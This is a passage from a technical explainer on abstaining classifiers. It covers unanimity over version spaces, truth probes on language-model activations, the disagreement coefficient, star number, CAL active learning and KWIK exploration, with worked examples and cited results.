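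Let yᵢ be +1 if labelled statement i is true and −1 if it is false, and call zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ its *signed vector*. A probe classifies statement i correctly exactly when w·zᵢ > 0, so the survivors are the probes that give every signed vector a positive score.

Suppose at least one probe fits all the labels. Then a new nonzero activation vector x is unanimously true exactly when

x = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ, with no aᵢ negative.

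It is unanimously false exactly when −x has this form. The vectors of this form make up a cone with its tip at the origin.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If x has this form, at least one aᵢ is positive because x isn't zero. Every survivor w gives each zᵢ a positive score, so w·x is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of which is positive. Every survivor therefore answers "true".

For the other direction, suppose x lies outside the cone. Farkas' lemma, a standard result, then gives weights v with v·x < 0 and v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. Some of the v·zᵢ may be zero, but they must all be positive for v to be a survivor. Adding a small enough positive multiple of any survivor w₀ to v makes every zᵢ's score positive and keeps x's score negative. The resulting probe is a survivor that answers "false" on x, so x isn't unanimously true. The same argument applied to −x proves the condition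 for "false".

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the vectors (1,0) and (0,1) are both labelled true. The surviving probes are then those with both weights positive.

- (2,1) is twice the first vector plus the second, so it is unanimously true.
- (−1,−2) is the negative of (1,2), which is the first vector plus twice the second, so it is unanimously false.
- (1,−1) is disputed. The weights (2,1) give it a score of 1, and the weights (1,2) give it −1.

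These two labels settle half of all directions in the plane. If a person checks (1,−1) and labels it false, the new signed vector is (−1,1), and the cone widens from 90 degrees to 135, which settles three quarters of all directions. But some directions remain disputed after any finite number of labels, because two surviving hypotheses can always differ slightly in the angle of their boundary.

The coefficients aᵢ also record why the learner answered. Anyone who doubts the answer for (2,1) can check the sum without trusting the software that found it.

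### A few hundred labels in 4,096 dimensions

Every vector in the cone is a sum of multiples of the labelled vectors, so it lies in their *span*, the set of all such sums. Any activation vector outside the span is therefore disputed.

This is a severe restriction for real language models. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, has activation vectors with 4,096 entries. Three hundred labelled statements span at most 300 of those dimensions, and a new statement's activation vector x would almost never lie exactly in that subspace. Like the list v in the first section, the part of x perpendicular to every labelled vector can be added to a probe's weights without changing any score on a labelled statement. Adding a suitable multiple of it gives either answer on x, even if that part is only a hundredth of the length of x. A learner using the full linear class therefore abstains on almost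 every statement that doesn't repeat a labelled one.

A successful fit also means little here. If the 300 labelled vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of 300 labels there is a probe that fits it, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Adding labels reduces abstention slowly. With 4,096 independent labelled vectors, every activation lies in the span, but most of the span is still outside the cone. If the builder labels one vector per dimension and the vectors are perpendicular to each other, the labels settle half of all directions in two dimensions, a quarter in three and 1 in 512 in ten. The statements people actually ask about may be easier or harder to settle than random directions. As an example of a harder case, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution in the plane for which linear classifiers abstain with probability 1 after any number of labels.

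With the full class of probes, the learner hardly ever answers, so the builder has to narrow the set before applying the unanimity rule. One option is to pick a shortlist of candidate probes. With 20 candidates, enumeration abstains at most 19 times. Another is to consider only probes that use a few chosen directions in activation space, perhaps ten. Either restriction may exclude the true probe, so the learner's answers are only as trustworthy as the choice of which probes to keep.

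### A parser that answers only when certain

Some linear problems are much easier because each label gives an exact number rather than a sign. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the unanimity rule to *semantic parsing*, which means translating a question in English into a formal database query. The learner treats the question as a collection of words and the query as a collection of *predicates*, symbols such as "city" or "OH" (for Ohio). It assumes that each word always contributes the same predicates and that the query consists of all of them. The training examples don't show which word produced which predicate.

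Suppose the learner has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its predicates. It can then work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first phrase from the second and adding the third. The words "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel, and the same calculation on the predicates gives "area" and "OH". Every mapping that fits the training examples must give this output, no matter which words it maps to which predicates.

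Khani and colleagues prove that this works in general if mappings can contain any real numbers. All the consistent mappings agree on a new input exactly when its word counts are a sum of multiples of the training inputs' word counts. The multiples can be negative because the labels give exact values, so the new input can lie anywhere in the span of the training inputs, not just in a cone. A builder who knows that two vectors score exactly 5 and 3 also knows that their difference must score 2, but knowing only that both scores are positive would leave the sign of the difference open.

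Correct word mappings use only nonnegative whole numbers, so allowing all real numbers adds many mappings that cannot be correct. These extra mappings can make the learner abstain more often, but including them is safe because any answer on which the larger version space agrees is also one on which the original agrees.

For the intermediate case, in which the numbers can be fractions but not negative, they found an efficient test that compares just two mappings. The first is any consistent mapping that is not at the edge of the consistent set. The second is drawn at random from a small ball around the first that extends in every direction in which consistent mappings can vary. If the two give the same output for a question, then with probability 1 all the consistent mappings do. When consistent mappings disagree on a question, those that match the first one's output form a slice of the ball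 with zero volume, so a random draw has zero probability of landing in it.

They tested the approach on artificial data and on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography. *Precision* is the share of the learner's answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the whole test set that it gets right. When precision is 100 percent, recall is also the share of questions the learner answers.

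| Data | Training and test examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 50 words and 20 predicates | 120 and 50 | 100% | up to 100% with enough training data |
| GeoQuery, predicates only | 600 and 280 | 100% | 70% |
| GeoQuery, complete queries | 600 and 280 | 100% | 59% |

Recall is lower for complete queries because the learner also had to assemble the predicates in the right order, and it abstained unless exactly one way of combining them had appeared in training. The best parser at the time had 91.1 percent precision and recall on GeoQuery, though without any guarantee.

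On the artificial data they also compared the rule with a single least-squares fit that abstained when its outputs were far from whole numbers. They drew hundreds of training subsets and picked those on which the two methods differed most. An unfavourable subset could reduce the unanimous learner's recall but never its precision, whereas the single fit gave wrong answers.

The method's assumptions were false for GeoQuery. English words don't always contribute the same predicates ("largest" means something different for a river and a city), so Khani and colleagues used pairs of adjacent words to capture some context. They also merged two predicates and dropped training examples that their equations couldn't fit. With those adjustments, the learner made no mistakes at any size of training set, which is encouraging. But 59 percent of 280 is only about 165 answers, and a system with a true error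 rate of nearly 2 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right. The result is therefore weaker than the guarantee, which holds only if the true mapping is in the set.

The learner can also use the span condition to choose which labels to request. An input that already lies in the span of earlier ones adds nothing, so the learner skips it. Khani and colleagues chose examples this way and needed half as many labels to reach the same recall as with random choice. Each label they requested added a dimension to the span, so the number of requests could never exceed the number of dimensions. True-or-false labels have no such limit, because they can keep narrowing the disagreement among linear probes without ever removing it.

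### Ten probes that agree

The two-mapping test doesn't work for truth probes, where it would mean training a few probes and answering whenever they agree, because truth probes give only true-or-false answers. On a disputed statement, two randomly chosen survivors almost always have different scores, but both scores may well be on the same side of the threshold.

Suppose the builder draws ten survivors at random, and 5 percent of all survivors disagree with the rest about a statement. The ten draws will miss that minority about 60 percent of the time. If only 1 percent disagree, ten draws will miss them 90 percent of the time, and the builder would need 299 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The minority may include the true probe, as it did when probe A was outvoted on the Great Wall. The two-fit test searches directly for a survivor that disagrees, so it finds one however rare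 it is.

Probes trained in the usual way are worse than random draws at detecting disagreement. Logistic regression with the standard penalty on large weights has one best solution, so ten runs with different random seeds produce the same probe ten times. Training on ten different subsets of the labels gives some variety. But the best weights are always a linear combination of the labelled activation vectors, so any part of a new activation outside the span of those vectors has no effect on any of the ten probes.

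Adding a third dimension shows the problem. Suppose (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are labelled true, and the new activation vector is (2,1,−5). Every probe trained in this way has zero weight on the third entry and positive weights on the first two, or zero on one of them if its subset left out that label. All of them therefore classify the new vector as true. But the probe with weights (1,1,1) also fits both labels, and it gives the new vector a score of −2. The trained probes agree because none of them uses the third entry, about which the labels provide no information.

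A sample is still useful as a first check. If two sampled survivors disagree, the question is certainly disputed, and the builder can abstain without running any fits. The builder needs the full test only when the sample agrees. To get a more varied sample, the builder can start training from large random weights and leave out the penalty. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a linear probe's weights only within the span of the labelled vectors, so the random part outside that span stays unchanged and the probes disagree about new directions.

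### Ruling out dissenters by distance

Another approach is to prove that no dissenter exists among probes that satisfy some extra condition. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) does this for image classifiers. It uses a fixed neural network to turn each image into a vector, and considers every classifier that could be placed on top of the network and whose scores don't change too fast.

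A classifier's *margin* for a class is its score for that class minus its highest score for any other. Khosravani assumes that no margin can change by more than L for each unit of distance between two vectors, and that every classifier in the version space gives each labelled image's correct class a margin of at least m, which can vary between images. A new image at a distance r from a labelled one then has a margin of at least m − Lr for the labelled image's class. If r is less than m/L, this margin is positive, so every classifier in the version space gives both images the same class. With m = 0.6 and L = 2, for example, the classifiers agree on every image less than 0.3 from the labelled one. One can also combine evidence from several labelled images to rule out the other classes one at a time.

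Khosravani tested the method on the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SVHN, a set of house-number digits, using vectors with 512 entries. With 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled, it answered on 51 percent when the labelled images were random, and on 80 percent when a simple algorithm had chosen them to cover as much of the space as possible. With the full linear class, it would have abstained on nearly all of them. The limit on L prevents this by excluding dissenting hypotheses that need very large weights. The network that produced the vectors had also been trained on separate images from the same datasets, which probably brought the vectors for images of the same class close together.

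More labels sometimes reduced the share of images the method answered. On SVHN, with labels chosen for coverage, that share fell from 78 to 61 percent as the labelled share rose from 0.5 to 5 percent. This cannot happen with a fixed starting set, where a new label can only remove hypotheses. Khosravani explains that each new set of labels also produces a newly trained classifier, from which the method takes its values of m and L. The version space therefore depends partly on which classifier training happens to produce. The guarantee covers agreement within that version space, and the paper reports low but nonzero error on the answered images.

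Khosravani suggests that future work could check a sample of classifiers in order to answer more often. This would produce more answers, but at least some of the extra ones would occur because the sample left out classifiers that disagree.

A builder of truth probes could use the same idea by limiting the length of the weight vector. If the part of a new activation vector outside the span has length 0.01, a probe needs weights of length at least 100 in that direction to shift its score by 1. A limit of 10 would rule that out, so small departures from the labelled statements would no longer make every question disputed. But the limit is another assumption about the true probe, and a builder with 300 labels in 4,096 dimensions can't test it on those labels, because probes above and below the limit may fit them perfectly.

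## How much stays in dispute after a given number of labels

The two-fit test checks one question at a time. A builder deciding how many labels to pay for also needs to know how often the surviving hypotheses will still disagree, and that depends on which questions arrive. We assume from here on that labelled and future questions come independently from the same distribution. This assumption affects only how often the learner abstains, not whether its unanimous answers are correct.

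### Five probes and 99 labels

Suppose the builder starts with five probes, one of which is the true hypothesis, and gets labels for 99 randomly drawn statements. On average, the learner will then abstain on at most 4 percent of new statements. For K probes and n random labels, the average abstention rate is at most (K − 1)/(n + 1).

The proof treats the new question as one more random draw.

1. Draw n + 1 questions, hold one out and label the other n. The average abstention rate is the probability that the survivors disagree about the held-out question.
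2. All the questions come independently from the same distribution, so it makes no difference which one the builder holds out. We can pick it at random from the n + 1.
3. If the survivors disagree about the held-out question, at least one of them is wrong about it. That hypothesis is right about the other n questions, because it survived their labels. It therefore misclassifies exactly one of the n + 1 questions.
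4. A hypothesis that misclassifies exactly one question can cause a dispute only when that question is the one held out. The true hypothesis misclassifies none. So at most K − 1 of the n + 1 questions would be in dispute if the builder held them out.
5. The chance of picking one of those questions is at most (K − 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose that, out of 100 statements, probe B misclassifies seven, probe D three, and probes C and E one each. If the builder holds out any one statement, the labels on the other 99 rule out B and D. C and E each survive only when the held-out statement is the one they get wrong. If C and E get different statements wrong, 2 of the 100 would be in dispute when held out.

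For a short list of hypotheses, a direct calculation gives a tighter upper limit. A probe that errs on a fraction p of statements survives n random labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and if it survives, it adds at most p to the disagreement region. Its expected contribution is therefore at most p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). With 99 labels, that maximum is about 0.37 percent, so four wrong probes cause disputes on at most 1.5 percent of new statements on average. The average reaches that limit when each probe errs on 1 percent of statements and no two err on the same one. A probe that is wrong half the time is eliminated almost at once, and one that is wrong once in a million statements hardly ever causes a dispute. A probe that errs about once in a hundred statements causes more trouble because it can survive 99 labels and still err often enough to matter.

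### The labels that matter

The held-out question argument gives a looser bound for a short list of hypotheses, but it also works for infinite sets because it relies on counting labels. A question would be in dispute without its label only if that label rules out a hypothesis that fits all the other labels.

Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, base their analysis on the *version space compression set*, the smallest subset of the labelled questions that produces the same version space as all of them. In the earlier run with seven questions, the label on the Great Wall statement alone removes B, C, D and E, so if the builder had labelled all seven, the compression set would contain only that statement.

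The compression set must include any label whose removal would let another hypothesis back in. The average abstention rate after n labels is therefore at most the average size of the compression set for n + 1 labels, divided by n + 1. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) gives this derivation. The earlier bound follows because, with K hypotheses, the compression set has at most K − 1 labels, each of which must rule out a hypothesis that the others leave.

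Some infinite sets of rules lead to less abstention than five probes do. One example is the set of all rules of the form "true for every number from a upwards", where a can be any number between 0 and 1. However many numbers the builder labels, the surviving rules disagree only between the largest number labelled "false" and the smallest labelled "true". The average abstention rate is at most 2/(n + 1) after n labels, or 2 percent after 99.

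At the other extreme, linear probes in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels on a few hundred linearly independent activation vectors, so for any label there is a probe that fits all the others and contradicts that one. With 300 labels and one new statement, the compression set therefore contains all 301 examples, and the bound is 301/301. This bound allows the learner to abstain on everything, and the learner does abstain on nearly everything.

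These are averages, and a builder may be unlucky with the labels. Wiener and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate after n labels is at most

(10c ln(en/c) + 4 ln(2/δ))/n,

where c is the size of the compression set and e is about 2.718. The builder can work out c from the labels already collected. For cut-offs, c is 2, and with 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 16 percent. That is very pessimistic. With uniformly distributed questions, the gap between the two labels that matter is below 0.5 percent in 95 out of 100 draws. General bounds of this kind are more useful for how the rate falls as labels accumulate than for the figure they give at any one point.

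### Perfect selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener ask how many questions a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. They call the share it answers its *coverage*, which is 1 minus the abstention rate. A learner achieves *perfect selective classification* if it is certain to have zero error on the questions it answers, whatever the distribution and whichever hypothesis in the set is true. The unanimity rule does this when realizability holds.

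As we have seen, no rule that never errs can abstain less often than the unanimity rule when an adversary picks the questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the same is true when the questions come from a fixed distribution, even though a random sample gives the learner some information about which questions are common. Suppose a rival learner answers a question x on which two survivors, h₁ and h₂, disagree, and its answer matches h₁. In a second world, h₂ is true, x has a small probability ε, and the n labelled questions share the rest equally. Since h₂ fits all the labels, the rival could receive exactly the same labelled sample in this world. It would then give the same answer to x, which would now be wrong, so its error is not certain to be zero.

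For a finite set, they also give a limit that holds with high probability. After n random labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

If there are fewer possible questions than hypotheses, the number of questions replaces K. For five probes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.5 percent with 99 labels and 0.65 percent with 1,000.

The abstention bound grows with K, whereas an ordinary learner that answers everything needs a number of labels that grows only with the logarithm of K. With a million hypotheses and 10,000 random labels, every survivor has an error rate below 0.17 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the builder could pick any of them and it would nearly always be right. The abstention bound is above 1 in this case, so it doesn't limit the share of questions in dispute. Even if each of a million survivors is rarely wrong, together they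 can leave every question in dispute because they can make their mistakes on different questions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the dependence on K is unavoidable in general. They use the singletons from the earlier example and a distribution that puts most of the probability on one extra question. For 800 hypotheses and 1,000 labels, their result gives at least a 5 percent chance that the learner abstains on about 10 percent of questions or more. The upper bound on the abstention rate in the same case is 56 percent, less than six times as high.

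For linear classifiers, they have one encouraging result and one discouraging one. The encouraging one applies when the questions come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions, the bell-shaped clouds of standard statistics. In d dimensions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most of the order

(log n)^(d²) / (n δ^((d+3)/2)).

The proof works because few of the labels matter. If a new point lies inside the region enclosed by the points labelled "true", every boundary that puts those points on its "true" side also puts the new point there. So only the corners of each labelled cloud can belong to the compression set, and a Gaussian cloud of n points has on average at most about (log n)^(d−1) corners.

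For fixed d, the rate falls almost as fast as 1/n, but in ten dimensions the exponent on the logarithm is 100. Even ignoring δ and the constant factor, the expression doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 10²⁸¹. Applying the held-out-question argument directly to the number of corners gives an average rate of order (log n)^(d−1)/n, which reduces the ten-dimensional figure to about 25 trillion labels. These are upper limits, and the learner may do much better, but neither limit guarantees anything with only a few hundred labels.

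For the distribution in the plane mentioned earlier, coverage stays at zero however many labels the learner has. The questions lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. For any unlabelled question on the right-hand arc, the tangent at that point has the rest of the arc on one side and the whole left-hand arc on the other. Shifting this line very slightly in either direction doesn't change the classification of any labelled question, so both shifted lines survive. They classify the new question differently, so the learner abstains. The same argument works for questions on the left-hand arc.

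Yet by a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote, after 10,000 labels every surviving line errs on fewer than 0.7 percent of questions, with 95 percent confidence, so any one of them would classify well. But different survivors can err on different small parts of the arcs, and together those parts cover the arcs completely.

### The disagreement coefficient

Cut-offs and lines on the two arcs are both infinite sets whose survivors soon become accurate, but the accurate cut-offs disagree on very little and the accurate lines disagree on everything. Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* measures this difference. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of questions, and let P(DIS(B(r))) be the probability that a random question falls in the disagreement region of B(r). The coefficient is

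θ(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(r)))/r over all r greater than r₀,

or 1 if that value is below 1. (Strictly it is a supremum, since the ratio may approach its largest value without reaching it.) The lower limit r₀ is there because the ratio may grow without bound as r shrinks. When it doesn't, one can set r₀ to zero and speak of a single number θ.

Suppose each rule is a cut-off on the line from 0 to 1 and questions are uniformly distributed along it. Two rules then differ on a fraction of questions equal to the distance between their cut-offs, so the rules in B(r) have cut-offs within r of the true one. These rules disagree only about numbers within r of the true cut-off, a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2 unless the true cut-off is at 0 or 1.

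For K hypotheses, θ is at most K − 1 on any distribution. A question is in the disagreement region of B(r) only if some hypothesis in B(r) gets it wrong. There are at most K − 1 wrong hypotheses, and each errs on at most a fraction r of questions, so the region contains at most a fraction (K − 1)r of questions.

For linear probes through the origin, suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions. Two probes whose weight vectors are an angle α apart disagree on a fraction α/π of directions, so B(r) contains the probes within an angle πr of the true one. These probes can disagree only about directions in a band within πr of the true probe's boundary. In two dimensions this band covers a fraction 2r of all directions. In many dimensions most directions lie close to any given boundary, so the band covers about r√(2πd) when r is small. The coefficient is therefore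 about 2.5√d. Wiener and colleagues quote a 2007 result of Hanneke's that puts it within a factor of 4 of π√d, or of 1/r₀ if that is smaller.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv explain that multiplying the coefficient θ by the largest error rate any survivor is likely to have gives an upper limit on the abstention rate. Suppose the set consists of a million evenly spaced cut-offs. After 10,000 labels, every survivor has an error rate below 0.17 percent, and θ is 2, so the abstention rate is below 0.34 percent. The formula that depends only on K gave no limit for this case.

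For linear probes on evenly spread directions, the survivors' error rates fall roughly as d/n, as Balcan and Long (2013) showed and Hanneke also derives. Ignoring constant factors, the abstention rate is then about θd/n. A 1 percent abstention rate takes about 66 million labels in 4,096 dimensions, where θ is about 160, but only about 7,300 in ten dimensions, where θ is about 7.3. Real activation vectors aren't spread evenly, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest how much a builder could gain by restricting the probes to a few chosen directions.

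On the two arcs, the coefficient is unbounded. For any r > 0, a line that cuts a small enough piece off one arc is in B(r), and such pieces together cover both arcs. So the disagreement region has probability 1, and the ratio is 1/r.

*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) gives a finite example of the same problem. It uses the kind of set that needs all K − 1 abstentions, in which each of n wrong hypotheses errs on a different one of n equally likely questions. All n are in B(1/n), and together they dispute every question, so the ratio is 1/(1/n) = n and the coefficient equals the number of questions.

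Small changes to the hypotheses or the distribution can move a problem from one extreme to the other. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) bounded the coefficient for decision trees, which classify a point by applying a series of tests, such as "is the first feature greater than 5?", and following a different branch for each result. If the n data points form a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, the coefficient for trees with at most d levels of tests is at most of the order (ln n)^d.

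Both assumptions are necessary. If a path can test a feature twice, it can require a value of at least 7 and then a value of at most 7. This isolates a thin slice of the grid, and many such slices cover most of it. The coefficient then grows at least as fast as the f-th root of n, where f is the number of features. With two features and two levels, increasing n from a million to a trillion multiplies (ln n)² by four and the square root of n by a thousand. If the points lie on a diagonal line instead of a grid, a tree can isolate any single point by testing each feature once. The coefficient is then n, as in the example of Hira and colleagues.

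A builder can't predict the abstention rate from knowing only that the probes are linear or that the classifiers are trees. The rate depends on whether accurate hypotheses can differ in many separate places, and that depends on the questions as well as the hypotheses.

*Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (2018) uses the disagreement coefficient in a problem where abstaining has a safe default. The algorithm looks for the lowest value of a function by repeatedly discarding candidate points. It discards a point only if all the hypotheses with no errors so far agree that the function's value there is above a certain level, and it keeps the points on which they disagree. Keeping disputed points slows the search somewhat, but if realizability holds, the algorithm can't discard the lowest point. The coefficient limits how many points it keeps unnecessarily.

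### Asking only about disputed questions

So far the builder has obtained a label for every question drawn, even when all the surviving hypotheses already agreed on the answer. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's algorithm, which later authors call CAL, skips those labels. Like enumeration, it requests a label and removes hypotheses only when the survivors disagree. But its questions are random draws, and when it has used all its allotted labels, it returns any one survivor, which then answers every later question.

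Hanneke points out that after seeing m random questions, CAL has exactly the version space that labeling all of them would have produced, because the labels it skipped would have removed no hypotheses. It requests labels only for the disputed questions.

The average number of labels it pays for follows from the abstention rates. CAL requests a label for question t + 1 with the same probability that the unanimity rule would abstain on it after t labels. For cut-offs this is at most 2/(t + 1), so over m questions CAL requests on average at most

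2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

labels, which is about 2 ln m + 1.2. The table compares this with labelling every question.

| Average abstention rate to reach | Random labels | CAL labels, average at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 19,999 | 21 |
| 0.0001% | 1,999,999 | 30 |

Cutting the abstention rate to a tenth takes ten times as many labels if the examples are drawn at random, but fewer than five additional labels if CAL chooses them. The number of labels needed to reach a target rate ε grows with 1/ε for random examples and with the logarithm of 1/ε for CAL. A surviving hypothesis can be wrong only where the survivors disagree, so the classifier that CAL returns has an error rate of at most ε.

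The same logarithm appears for any finite set of hypotheses with a small disagreement coefficient. Hira and colleagues describe a version of CAL that works in rounds. In each round, the learner draws k questions from the current disagreement region, requests all their labels and removes the hypotheses that those labels contradict. With the right k, the region shrinks by at least half in every round.

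Let Δ be the probability of the disagreement region at the start of a round. The surviving hypotheses all agree with the true hypothesis outside the region, so they err only inside it. A hypothesis that errs on more than a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region is consistent with k random labels from it with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))ᵏ. If k is at least 2θ ln(KR/δ), where R is the number of rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ no such hypothesis survives any round. The hypotheses that remain after the round then have an overall error of at most Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, their disagreement region has probability at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

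The region therefore falls below ε after about log₂(1/ε) rounds, and the total number of labels is about

2θ ln(KR/δ) × log₂(1/ε).

For a million evenly spaced cut-offs, with θ = 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, CAL's guarantee requires ten rounds of 77 labels, or 770 in all. The corresponding guarantee for random labelling requires (θ/ε) ln(K/δ) labels, or about 34,000. When ε is one in a million, the guarantees require 1,600 labels for CAL and about 34 million for random labelling. These figures are high because they cover unlucky draws and use only the number of cut-offs and the coefficient θ.

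CAL reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of questions it has to process. With cut-offs, it still needs about 2,000 questions to reach an abstention rate of 0.1 percent. Near the end, only about one question in a thousand is in dispute, and with linear probes the builder has to run the disagreement test on every question. This is usually worthwhile, since unlabelled statements are plentiful and a linear fit takes much less work than a careful human check.

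CAL also waits for disputed questions to turn up instead of choosing the most useful one. A learner that could ask about any number would use binary search, asking about the midpoint of the disputed stretch each time. This would leave 0.1 percent in dispute after ten labels, whereas CAL needs up to 16 on average. Hanneke notes that methods like CAL sometimes need more labels than the best possible method but do surprisingly well for such simple procedures.

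When the coefficient is large, CAL saves nothing. On the two arcs, every new question is in dispute, so CAL requests every label. In the example with n equally likely questions, it requests a label the first time each question appears.

Wiener and colleagues study hypothesis sets with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of questions that the set can answer in every possible combination of ways. For problems where random labelling needs a number of labels at least proportional to 1/ε, they prove that CAL needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels exactly when the coefficient grows no faster than a power of log(1/r₀). It is also exactly under this condition that the abstention rate after n random labels falls as 1/n, apart from powers of log n. If a builder's probes still disagree about most statements after many random labels, CAL probably won't need far fewer labels.

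### The worst case over all distributions

The coefficient depends on the distribution of questions and on the true hypothesis, and the builder may know neither. In 2015 Hanneke and Yang introduced the *star number*, which depends only on the hypothesis set. It is the largest s for which there are questions x₁, …, xₛ, a central hypothesis h₀ in the set, and other hypotheses h₁, …, hₛ in the set such that, among these s questions, each hᵢ differs from h₀ only on xᵢ. If there is no largest s, the star number is infinite.

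For cut-offs, s is 2. If one question lies just below the central cut-off and another just above it, moving the cut-off past either one changes only that question's answer. With three questions, at least two lie on the same side, and changing the answer to the farther one also changes the answer to the nearer. For K hypotheses, s is at most K − 1, and singletons reach that limit. For straight lines in the plane, s is infinite, because if h₀ passes between the two arcs, then however many questions lie on the right-hand arc, a line can cut off any one of them alone.

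Hanneke and Yang prove that s is the largest possible value of both the compression set's size and the coefficient, over all distributions and true hypotheses. The average abstention rate after n random labels is therefore at most s/(n + 1) on every distribution. Hanneke also shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate is at most (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/n. The larger constants in this second bound matter for small samples. For s = 4, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the second bound is 15 percent, while the bound on the average is 0.4 percent.

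If s is finite, a learner that never errs and receives T questions one at a time needs to abstain on at most about s log T of them, whatever the distribution, so the share on which it abstains shrinks towards zero as T grows. This shrinkage cannot be guaranteed for every distribution if s is infinite. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) states this result, which it credits to Hanneke.

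Most sets of linear probes have an infinite star number, so any guarantee about their abstention rate requires some knowledge of the activations. A builder who doesn't know how activations are distributed can still measure the rate directly, because checking whether the surviving probes disagree about a statement doesn't require its label. If they disagree about 40 out of 1,000 fresh unlabelled statements, the abstention rate is probably between 3 and 5.5 percent on statements from the same source. The builder can repeat the test after each batch of labels and stop labelling when the rate is low enough or has barely changed.

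## Abstention when questions are not drawn from the labelled distribution

A measured abstention rate of 4 percent applies only to statements like the ones the builder sampled. Suppose those statements came from encyclopedia articles, and the surviving probes disagreed mainly about popular errors. If a quiz site uses the learner to check a list of common myths, the learner may abstain on nearly all of them. But any answer it gives is still correct, provided the labels were correct and one surviving probe is right about every quiz question.

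The proof of correctness holds wherever the questions come from, but the bounds on the abstention rate assume that questions are drawn from the labelled distribution, and they fail if somebody picks questions because they are hard.

If no question is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the labelled one, the abstention rate is at most c times as high. With c = 3, a rate of 4 percent can rise to at most 12 percent, but with c = 25 it can reach 100 percent. It can also reach 100 percent if the new distribution includes questions that the labelled one never produces.

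Under the same shift, an ordinary probe's error rate can rise from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent while it answers as readily as before. With the unanimity rule, the builder would at least see the abstentions. But the rule's guarantee against errors now requires realizability to hold on the new questions too. If every surviving probe tracks truth in encyclopedia articles but none does in legal contracts, they may all agree on a wrong answer about a contract.

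Questions can also depend on the learner's earlier answers. A user who wants approval for a false claim might reword it until the learner answers "true". Rewording can't succeed while the true hypothesis survives, because that hypothesis classifies every wording correctly. But this guarantee requires the hypotheses to stay fixed. If developers reward a language model for statements that the learner accepts, training changes the model's activations, and probe A may no longer track truth.

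### Agents that collect their own data

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions affect which inputs it receives next. They took the idea from Rmax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. Rmax estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. It treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has tried that action in that state often enough for an accurate estimate. When it plans, it assumes that every unknown pair brings the largest possible reward. The agent therefore either does nearly as well as possible using known pairs or tries an unknown pair and learns from it. This limits the number of steps on which it acts badly.

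Li and colleagues realised that the argument only needs a predictor that is accurate whenever it answers and outputs ⊥ a limited number of times. For Rmax, each transition probability can be treated as the bias of a coin. Estimating one bias to within 0.1, with a 5 percent chance of failure, takes 185 tosses. Ten states and four actions give 400 probabilities, and dividing the permitted failure chance equally among them raises the requirement to 485 tosses each. Each step provides one toss for all ten possible next states, so 485 steps for each of the 40 state-action pairs, or 19,400 exploratory steps in total, are enough.

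An agent can use any KWIK learner, not just a table of coins, as its model of the world and explore wherever the learner outputs ⊥. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) describes the general result that, with high probability, the number of suboptimal actions such an agent takes is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

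### The path the agent never tries

A small navigation problem in the paper by Li and colleagues shows what goes wrong without ⊥. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has a known list of three numbers, x, and its cost is w·x, where w is a list of weights. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them and sees the cost of an edge only when it crosses it.

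| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper first gives the bottom path's cost as 15, but its own later calculation gives 14.)

The agent starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It observes that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A standard regression program might fit the weights [1, 1, 1], which match both observations exactly. With those weights the middle path looks cheapest, so the agent takes it again, sees the same costs, keeps the same weights and never discovers that the top path is cheaper. More trips along the middle path wouldn't correct the weights, and testing on held-out trips wouldn't reveal the error,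 because the wrong weights predict every cost on that path perfectly.

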